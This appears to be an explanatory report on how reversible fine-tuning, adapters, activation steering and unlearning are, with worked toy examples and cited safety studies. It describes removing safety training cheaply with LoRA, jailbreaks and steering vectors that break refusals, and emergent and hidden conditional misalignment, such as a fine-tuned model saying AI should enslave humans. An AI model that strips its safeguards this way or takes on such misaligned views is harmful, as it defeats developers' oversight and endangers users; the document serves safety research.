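# Reversible and Permanent Changes to AI Models: Steering, Unlearning and Fine-Tuning Compared for Safety

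## What it means to reverse a change to a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its weights, billions of numbers learned in training, determine how it turns an input into an output. For each input, the model computes new activations, which are intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. The weights stay the same from one conversation to another unless someone changes them. Training is expensive, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

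Developers continue to change a model after its main training run. They may want it to refuse requests for weapon designs, or to forget a book it should never have learned. Four kinds of change are relevant here. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing the training on new examples. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original ones stay fixed. Activation steering pushes the model's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, usually using a forget set (data whose influence should go) and a retain set (data whose influence should stay).

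### The claim that steering is reversible

Some of these changes are much easier to reverse than others, and some researchers count this in favour of the easy ones. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should be considered alongside fine-tuning as a way of adapting models, because it allows "local and reversible behavioral change without parameter updates". Steering is local in that it acts at chosen points inside the model during a run. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape of possible behaviour, and steering to deflecting one path through it. They call fine-tuning "hard to reverse", and they think the difference matters most in safety-critical settings, where an operator may need to switch a change on or off at short notice.

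Their comparison rates ten methods on eight criteria, including reliability, data efficiency and reversibility. They define reversibility as how far one can undo or adjust an adaptation without lasting side effects on the model. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus that studies systematically report a limitation, and a zero that the evidence is mixed or limited. The ratings for reversibility are as follows.

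| Method | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, and examples placed in the prompt | + | The change lasts only as long as the prompt |
| Full fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards answers that human raters prefer) | − | The weights change permanently, and going back requires retraining from the base model |
| Adapter modules | + | One can remove or swap them without affecting the base model |
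| Soft prompts (learned vectors placed before the input) | + | One can easily remove them |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a compact kind of adapter) | + | "Fully reversible" |
| Steering, in all three families they compare | + | It acts while the model runs and modifies no parameters |

In this column, every method that leaves the original weights unchanged gets a plus, and the two that overwrite them get a minus. Steering therefore gets the same mark as prompts and adapters. The table has no row for unlearning, although the paper mentions research on unlearning as a sign that reversibility is becoming more important.

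The evidence behind the column is also thin. Ostermann and colleagues remark that researchers rarely evaluate reversibility directly, since the answer is often trivial, and they describe their ratings in general as "indicative rather than definitive". In the appendix that justifies the ratings, only the entry for one steering family cites a study to support its reversibility mark. The other marks are based on how the method is built, which is reasonable, but a particular deployment may not match the design. The reason given for the minus is also a little odd, because anyone who can retrain from the base model still has the model as it was before fine-tuning. A developer needs to retrain only to drop one change while keeping later ones.

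### Three questions behind one word

Defining "reversible" by side effects on the model works for an engineer choosing between methods, but it is too narrow for judging safety, where people use the word to mean at least three different things.

One kind of reversal is rollback, in which the developer returns the model to an earlier state. A developer wants this option when an update has made the model rude or inaccurate.

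Another meaning is recovery, in which someone regains a capability or a fact that a change was meant to suppress. If that person is an attacker, the developer wants recovery to fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, describes the safety behaviour that fine-tuning installs as "cheaply reversible when weights are available". A few lines later it calls the removal of such protections "irreversible when weights are public". It presents both as problems, and the two claims are consistent because an outsider can undo the developer's safety training, but the developer cannot then repair the outsider's copy.

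Whether a capability can be recovered depends on whether a change removed it or only suppressed it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Position*. They argue that developers should treat hard limits on what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. By their standard, a limit succeeds only if nobody can draw out the forbidden capability, whether through ordinary use or deliberate attack. Training on examples of refusals or on human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities. Unlearning is meant to remove them, but the paper cites several studies in which supposedly removed knowledge re-emerged. A steering vector that stops a model from discussing pathogens would be easy to roll back but would do badly by this standard, because everything the model knew about pathogens is still in its weights.

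Restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo the effects the changed model has already had. Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice about drug doses for a week before its developer notices. Loading last week's checkpoint may take minutes, but that does not help patients who have already followed the advice. Publishing a model's weights also has effects that the developer cannot undo, because it can remove the file from its own site but cannot recall copies that others have made. No technique for changing a model directly undoes such effects, and a quick rollback can at most shorten the time during which harm accumulates.

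### A two-by-two example

Rollback is the most mechanical of these questions, and a model small enough to write out shows what it requires. Take a single layer with four weights, arranged in a matrix $W_0$, and an input $x$. The layer multiplies the two to produce its activations $h$:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=W_0x=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

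Fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta W$ to the weights and stores the sum over the original:

$$W_1=W_0+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1\\0.25&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The same input now gives (2.5, 1.75). To restore the original weights, the developer needs either a checkpoint of $W_0$ or a record of $\Delta W$ to subtract. $W_1$ alone is not enough, because any matrix of the same size could have been the original, given a suitable update. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, calls this "structural irreversibility": once training has overwritten the shared weights, no general procedure restores the original behaviour without a saved copy or retraining. The term overstates the problem, since copying the weights file before training prevents it.

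Without the checkpoint, the developer could still recover the toy layer's original weights from records of its old behaviour. If the developer had logged that the input (1, 0) once gave (1, 0) and that (0, 1) once gave (2, 1), those two outputs would be the columns of $W_0$. A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the developer couldn't read its weights off the records this way. The developer would have to search for weights that reproduce the old behaviour, and Konduru finds no guarantee of an exact answer to that problem.

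An adapter leaves $W_0$ where it is and computes a correction beside it. In *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W_0+BA)\,x=\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

At this size the adapter is no smaller than the full matrix, since both have four numbers. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, an adapter of the same form needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. To undo the change, the developer stops computing $BA$, and $W_0$ gives (3, 1) again. Konduru calls this step "unloading" and reports that it restored the original model to within numerical precision.

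However, a developer can add $BA$ into the weights for speed and store only the sum. *LoRA* points out that subtracting $BA$ then recovers $W_0$, but this requires keeping $B$ and $A$. A developer who deletes the adapter after merging it and has no checkpoint cannot recover $W_0$, just as after fine-tuning without a checkpoint. Knowing that the change was low-rank does not help much, because many different low-rank matrices could have gone into the sum.

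Steering adds a vector to the activations after the multiplication. Adding (2, −2) changes the layer's output from (3, 1) to (5, −1) without changing any weights. To undo this, the developer just stops adding the vector and doesn't need a saved copy of anything. But someone may instead add the same vector to the layer's bias, a stored constant that the layer adds to every output. The change is then part of the model file, and undoing it requires the old bias or the vector.

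Steering and fine-tuning can be hard to tell apart from a model's output alone. On the input (1, 1), the fine-tuning above shifted the output by (−0.5, 0.75), and a steering vector with those values would have had the same effect. The two no longer match on the input (1, −1), where the same fine-tuning shifts the output by (1.5, −0.25). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends this comparison to full-sized models and finds the two kinds of change equivalent to a first approximation, as long as the updates are small. In its experiments, trained activation shifts came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04 percent of the parameters trained. Since two changes can have nearly the same effect on a model's answers even when only one is easy to undo, ease of rollback must depend on where the change is made and what the developer kept.

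Unlearning usually changes a model's weights, so developers can reverse it the same way they reverse fine-tuning, by restoring a saved copy of the original weights $W_0$. But that copy still contains everything the unlearning was supposed to remove, so anyone who steals it can recover that material as easily as the developer can.

### Who can reach the weights

Whether a given method's changes can be reversed also depends on the user's access to the model. The most restricted users, who can only type prompts and read replies, cannot switch off a steering vector, detach an adapter or load a checkpoint. They can try to reverse a change only through the prompt, which sometimes works. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that when a model is good at learning from its prompt, users can put removed knowledge back that way. To do so, they must already have some of that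 knowledge.

Customers who depend on a company's servers can do little to roll back a model either. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for several older versions, including one of GPT-4. A business that preferred the old version cannot simply return to it, even if it kept careful records. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, and in some cases a customer may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

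A fine-tuning service gives the customer more access. The customer supplies examples, and the provider changes the weights on its own machines. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a service in which the customer's program calls functions that generate text, compute the training signal, update the weights and save the state, while the provider runs the hardware and stores the checkpoints. The customer can then roll back a change through the provider. Recovery also becomes easier, because the customer can train against the developer's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service. But the provider still holds the weights and can refuse a job or delete its result.

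This middle level is shrinking at OpenAI, which closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had not used it before, and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from January 6, 2027. The models Thinking Machines Lab offers are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify their weights. A customer who wants to escape the provider's supervision can therefore download the base model and train it elsewhere.

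Anyone who has a model's weights can do everything to that copy that the developer can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that they can easily disable add-on safeguards, such as a second model that screens requests. Removing safeguards inside the weights takes more work but can be cheap. In a study that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They used LoRA, one of the methods given a plus for reversibility.

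This problem also affects strong models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, and a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include what it can do after malicious fine-tuning. If a steering vector serves as a safeguard, only the developer can switch it off while the model runs on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can run the model without the vector, and the developer cannot switch it back on for them.

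## Fine-tuning and what a saved copy can undo

Ostermann and colleagues call the changes made by full fine-tuning permanent, but whether a developer can undo them depends largely on what the developer saved.

### One training run

A fine-tuning run starts from examples, each pairing an input with the answer the developer wants. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained models on 5,400 coding examples and held back another 600 for checking. For each input, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how badly these predictions fit the wanted answer. At each token, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls.

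The training program then computes the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after step $t$, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step, so one pass through their data took 43 steps. They trained adapters, so the same rule updated only the added weights.

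Suppose a model has just two weights, its scores for starting an answer with a refusal and for starting it with compliance. The usual formula raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so scores of (2, 0) become probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. The model is then trained on one example in which the answer complies. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities: (0.88, 0.12) − (0, 1) = (0.88, −0.88). At a learning rate of 1, far larger than any real one, the new scores are (1.12, 0.88), and the probability of a refusal drops to 56 percent.

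As with the two-by-two layer, a developer can restore (2, 0) from a saved copy or a record of the update, though in a full-sized model subtracting the update may leave small rounding errors that loading the saved copy avoids. A developer with neither can only train in the other direction. One step on an example that refuses gives scores of (1.56, 0.44) and a refusal rate of 75 percent. This step is smaller than the original update because the model's prediction was less wrong. The refusal rate passes its original 88 percent on the fourth step, which takes it to 90 percent.

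In this tiny model, matching the old refusal rate would restore all the old behaviour, because the model has only one behaviour. A real model has billions of weights, and many different settings of them would give the same refusal rate on a test but different behaviour elsewhere. So further training can restore a behaviour that the developer measures, but it doesn't recover the old weights, and behaviours the developer didn't measure may still differ from the original.

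### What safety training leaves in place

Developers use fine-tuning to make models safe, and the change it makes is small. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) measured this change by subtracting a model's weights before safety training ($W_{\mathrm{IT}}$) from its weights afterward ($W_{\mathrm{ST}}$), so $\Delta W=W_{\mathrm{ST}}-W_{\mathrm{IT}}$. The researchers worked mainly with small models trained on an artificial language. Each input paired an operation with an object, as in "design a bomb" or "design a cycle", because neither part alone makes a request unsafe. They then checked several of the results on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.

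The difference $\Delta W$ clearly affected unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones. Its output pointed mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce, which moved the unsafe inputs into a separate cluster. The researchers could also scale the change by setting the weights to $W_{\mathrm{IT}}+\alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\alpha=0$ gives the old model and $\alpha=1$ the new one. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the weakest of their safety methods more resistant to attack, with no loss on safe inputs. Anyone with both copies can therefore undo, halve or strengthen a safety update without more training.

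The same experiments suggest that the old abilities survive safety training. Jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around that training, produced activations much like those of safe inputs. $\Delta W$ then had little effect, and the model carried out the unsafe task. Against one of the stronger safety methods in the artificial setting, jailbreaks succeeded 31.5 to 97.2 percent of the time, depending on their type. A model could hardly do this if safety training had deleted the ability. These models are small by today's standards, but more recent work on larger ones suggests the same thing.

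### Refusals lost to harmless data

If safety training is a thin layer, later training may disturb it by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions, code, maths problems and medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of such requests. After 200 steps of LoRA training on general instructions or code, it complied with 34 to 59 percent, and after full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data, with 54 to 84 percent. Training on maths or medical questions mostly left refusals intact, although maths problems weakened them in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Repeating the same training with a different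 random seed changed compliance by as much as 26 points.

The researchers tested whether these models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still classified at least 97.7 percent of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 92 percent of the harmful ones. A few tokens later, just before the model starts its answer, the probe missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

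A probe shows what information the activations carry, but the model may not use that information. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data mostly breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. If so, further training may restore refusals fairly easily, since it needs to rebuild only that link. Restoring the checkpoint would certainly bring refusals back, but would also discard whatever the customer wanted the model to learn.

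### Emergent misalignment and its repair

Fine-tuning can also cause failures that a developer is less likely to predict than lost refusals. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes one called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, for example asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 percent for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1. Models trained this way typically still refuse openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem.

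Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20 percent comes from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6 percent. Using their own 240 prompts, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Insecure code may just be a weak trigger, since Rao, Gong and colleagues produced the effect in a 14-billion-weight model with risky financial advice in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). Researchers also dispute why such narrow data has such broad effects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes.

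Fine-tuning can quickly repair a misaligned model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5 percent of answers misaligned after the same number of steps. The researchers traced much of the misbehaviour to a "toxic persona", a direction in the model's activations that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. If bad data mainly amplifies something the model already had, it is less surprising that a few good examples can weaken it.

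Even in that experiment, the repair was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated data had suppressed the broad misbehaviour more effectively than it had suppressed the insecure coding that led to it.

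Follow-up studies in 2026 tested whether misalignment remained after such repairs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards it looked fine on the standard questions. When the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the original coding data, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from an untouched GPT-4o. Mixing the good data in from the start hid much more misalignment. A GPT-4o trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 percent of the time with the coding prompt.

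Work by Rao and colleagues suggests that part of the quick repair may be a change of style. They trained their model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair it, and the second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They tested one model, mainly on one dataset, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result.

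A repaired model may also become misaligned faster than one that was never misaligned. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 2 to 8 billion weights to behave better or worse, then trained them in the opposite direction, then repeated the first kind of training. The reversal was quick in both cases. The third stage started from checkpoints that scored about the same as the original model, but the behaviour from the first stage still returned faster the longer that stage had lasted. A few steps of bad training were enough to bring back emergent misalignment.

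Their theory explains how two models with the same test score can differ in this way. Let $s$ be the chance of a bad answer, $b$ and $g$ the probabilities of each opening word within bad and good answers, and $p$ the same probabilities in the new training data. In the simplest case, where training on one word has no direct effect on the scores of others and good and bad answers never open with the same word, a training step changes $s$ in proportion to

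$$s(1-s)\left[(b-g)\cdot p\;-\;s\,(b\cdot b)\;+\;(1-s)\,(g\cdot g)\right]$$

Suppose two models both give bad answers 1 percent of the time. Good answers have two equally likely openings. Bad answers also have two possible openings, and the new training data always use the same one. In a model that was never misaligned, that opening might account for half of the bad answers, which makes the bracket 0.99. In a repaired model, it might account for nine in ten because of the earlier bad training, which makes the bracket 1.39. The repaired model would then start to relapse about 40 percent faster, although a test of its answers would show no difference. Huang and colleagues could not measure these quantities in full-sized models, so their experiments support the theory only indirectly.

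Researchers have also tried to repair models by steering them, with weaker results so far. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers made Llama-3.3-70B misaligned by training it on risky financial data, then steered it with an honesty vector taken from the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the variant.

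A checkpoint from before the bad training has no leftovers from it, and one from partway through may be good enough. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies throughout their runs and looked for the latest one that was not measurably worse than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven open-model runs that showed emergent misalignment, this copy had learned 93 percent of the task on average (range 75 to 100). In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, it came at step 8 of 40. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about stopping early, because the model they followed kept improving at its task as misalignment grew. An early copy can also have hidden problems. Under adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version.

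### Removing data with an old checkpoint

Going back to a checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since, but a developer often wants to remove only certain documents, for example because someone has asked to have their personal data deleted under European law. The developer can't simply subtract the effect of those documents from the weights. Training usually mixes documents together, so the unwanted ones have no separate update, and later updates build on weights that those documents have already changed.

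Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, estimate the missing update instead. They take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model saw the documents and train a copy of it on the forget set alone, which gives $\theta_1$. They then subtract the difference, scaled by a chosen number $\alpha$, from the final model $\theta_D$:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}}=\theta_D-\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

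If a retain set is available, they can add a similar vector for the data worth keeping.

The method did well at removing misinformation. In one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on false documents about well-known subjects. It then answered 44.3 percent of questions about those subjects correctly, compared with 64.8 percent for a model that never saw the documents. Using a checkpoint from just before that training, the method restored accuracy to 64.0 percent. The best of the other unlearning methods reached 49.2 percent.

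A benchmark of invented authors was harder. The researchers tried to make the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2 forget 20 of 200 authors, and a judge model compared its answers with the truth and with the answers of a model never trained on those 20. Before unlearning, the judge picked the truth as the closest match for 81 percent of questions about the forgotten authors, and afterwards for 16 percent. Unlearning therefore removed most of the facts, but it did not reproduce the never-trained model, whose answers were the closest match only 42 percent of the time. It also lowered accuracy on the other authors from 94 to 82 percent.

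The checkpoint doesn't have to be recent. OLMo-2's developers trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, and using a copy saved after 500 billion still removed most of the effect of the misinformation. In the test on invented authors, that copy did more damage, and accuracy on the remaining authors fell to 64 percent. It matters more that the checkpoint was saved before the model saw the documents, since one saved afterwards worked less well. A checkpoint from before is also safer to store than a copy kept for reversing an unlearning run, because it never contained the unwanted material. The developer still needs the documents to compute the update. Question-and-answer scores are also a weaker check than a relearning test, which briefly retrains the model to see whether the knowledge returns.

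### Permanent for whom

A developer with good records can usually undo fine-tuning by restoring a checkpoint saved before it, but this also discards any useful training done since. Reversing a fault found after a week therefore loses much less than reversing one found after a year of further updates. Without a checkpoint, the change to the weights is permanent, though the change in behaviour may not be.

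A customer of a fine-tuning service can usually return to the provider's original model for as long as the provider offers it. Whether the customer can also return to a point partway through training depends on the service. Thinking Machines Lab lets customers save a model's state during training, so they could try early copies like those that helped Schreiber and Goldstein. The two researchers had no access to such copies for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of its usual value. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance. A customer who discovers the misalignment later would have to train the model back to good behaviour, which will no longer be possible at OpenAI once it stops taking new fine-tuning jobs.

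Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can restore its own copy but nobody else's. Some users will weaken the model's refusals by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can do this, as Cao and colleagues found. Others may remove safeguards on purpose. If the released model itself turns out to be faulty, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people who downloaded the first one switch.

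## Activation steering and its side effects while switched on

Steering is easy to switch off, so its safety depends mostly on what it does to the model while it is on.

### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of examples that differ in the trait the developer wants to control. To make a model briefer, one set might pair questions with short answers and the other might pair the same questions with long ones. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

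$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h_l(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h_l(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of examples with the trait, $N$ is the set without it, and $h_l(x)$ is the model's activations at layer $l$ on example $x$. The sets can be small. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) made their vectors from 256 training examples and used another 100 for validation.

While the model runs, the program adds the vector to the activations at that layer, usually for every token. It first scales the vector to length 1, written $\hat v$, and then multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$:

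$$h_l'=h_l+\alpha\,\hat v$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations. The short answers give (5, 0) and (3, 2), which average (4, 1), and the long answers give (2, 4) and (0, 6), which average (1, 5). Subtracting the long average from the short one gives (3, −4), which has length 5, so $\hat v$ is (0.6, −0.8). If a new question produces (3, 4), steering at a strength of 2.5 changes this to (4.5, 2). If a later layer scores ending the answer by subtracting the second number from the first, the score rises from −1 to 2.5. Under the logistic formula, the chance of stopping there rises from 27 to 92 percent.

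Steering has no visible effect if its strength is too low and produces nonsense if it is too high. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) set the strength as a multiple $c$ of the average length of the activations at the layer. They tried values of $c$ from 0.25 to 2 and measured the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores barely fell at values up to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 0.5 for the Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 models. Even these values change the activations substantially. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the activations, so adding one at $c = 0.75$ turns them by about 37 degrees.

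Developers can also find a direction by training the vector with gradient descent until the model gives the answers they want, or by taking it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these entries features and label them by the kind of text that activates them, such as Portuguese or Python code. Some methods remove a direction instead of adding one. Directional ablation, for example, subtracts the part of the activations $h$ that lies along a unit vector $u$, which gives $h-(u\cdot h)\,u$.

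Changing the strength of a steering vector can change what it steers a model towards. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also made pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt designed these vectors to have these effects, and ordinary ones may be more predictable. Still, a developer who has tested a vector at one strength can't safely assume it will have the same effect at another strength or when combined with a second vector.

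### What switching it off restores

Once the program stops adding the vector, the same question gives exactly (3, 4) again, because the weights never changed. This does not apply if someone has written the push into the weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that one such edit, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to a small Qwen model, reduces to a form of steering.

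Text that the model produced under steering stays in the conversation after steering is switched off. A chat model receives the whole conversation as input at each turn, including its own replies. If its last ten answers were short because of steering, the eleventh may be short even without the vector, because the model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. This matters more when a steered reply contained a plan, code or a false claim that later steps build on. To remove this influence, the operator has to go back to the point before steering began or start a new conversation.

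To save time, programs that run language models usually store some of the values they compute for earlier tokens and reuse them for later ones. Values that depend on steered activations remain in this store after the steering stops, and they affect every later token in the conversation. The operator can remove them by discarding the store and recomputing it from the text. This takes little computation, but an operator could easily miss the need for it.

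### Weakened refusals

The brevity example can also show how a harmless vector might affect safety. Suppose another part of the model computes a score for refusing a request by subtracting 3 from the second activation. Before steering, the activation is 4, so the score is 1 and the chance of refusal is 73 percent. Steering towards brevity lowers the activation to 2, so the score falls to −1 and the chance of refusal to 27 percent. This unintended effect occurs because brevity and refusal depend on the same activation.

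Korznikov and colleagues tested how often something like this happens in real models, using 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and chat models from four families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Steering in random directions raised compliance to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. In the largest test on Llama-3.1-8B, they combined 1,000 random vectors with all 100 requests, and 4.6 percent of the combinations produced a harmful answer. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 3.8 percent. A second model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so these figures exclude gibberish.

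Features from a sparse autoencoder, which developers might want to use, were no safer. They also averaged 4.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, and 817 of the 1,000 features broke the refusal of at least one request. The worst broke 35, although its label was about modal verbs. Harmful features had almost no overlap with the known direction for refusal, so checking whether features point away from that direction would do little to screen out the dangerous ones. A feature's success in breaking one refusal also didn't predict its success on other requests very well, which makes a short safety test less informative.

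An average of 4.6 percent is much lower than the harmful compliance rates that Cao and colleagues measured after fine-tuning the same model on ordinary instructions or code. We can't rank the methods from these results, because the two studies used different tests and a random vector does nothing useful for a customer. But the results do suggest that a developer who rejects steering because it weakens refusals should not assume that fine-tuning weakens them less.

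Steering vectors made for a practical purpose can do more damage than random vectors do on average. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using vectors made from average differences in activations. Steering Qwen 14B towards "Self-Awareness" raised its rate of harmful answers from 4 to 42 percent, and adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80 percent. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found similar damage from vectors meant to make models more compliant or to make them produce JSON, a standard data format. Those vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the activations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. This fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that safety training works by moving unsafe inputs into a separate cluster, since moving them back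 would undo some of the training's effect.

Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to answer such requests. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of wanted behaviour so that the models would keep refusing those. They measured safety on harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak prompts. The results for vectors made from average differences were as follows, in percent before and after steering.

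| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The third column of results shows that the steered model was less safe under jailbreaks. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would probably release it. All five methods tested had this effect in all four models, so the loss was not specific to this recipe.

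One of the five, partial orthogonalization, is designed to separate the two kinds of refusal geometrically. In the brevity example, this would mean deleting the part of the push that affects refusal, which changes (1.5, −2) to (1.5, 0) and makes the activations (4.5, 4). The chance of refusal stays at 73 percent, but the chance of stopping rises to 62 percent instead of 92. The real method applies the same idea to the vector for mistaken refusals, then ablates what is left. Safety on plain harmful requests improved or stayed within 3 points of the original, but under jailbreaks it fell by 9 to 25 points. The toy calculation works because a single known direction controls refusal. The results suggest that resistance to jailbreaks depends on more than the direction the method protects.

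### Effects on other behaviours

Refusal is only one behaviour that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, ran five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the effects with 17 datasets. These cover harmful answers, bias, false statements, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery. They call unintended change entanglement and calculate it from the score $y_d$ on each dataset $d$ outside the targeted area:

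$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight. If three scores change by +10, −10 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 8.2 points.

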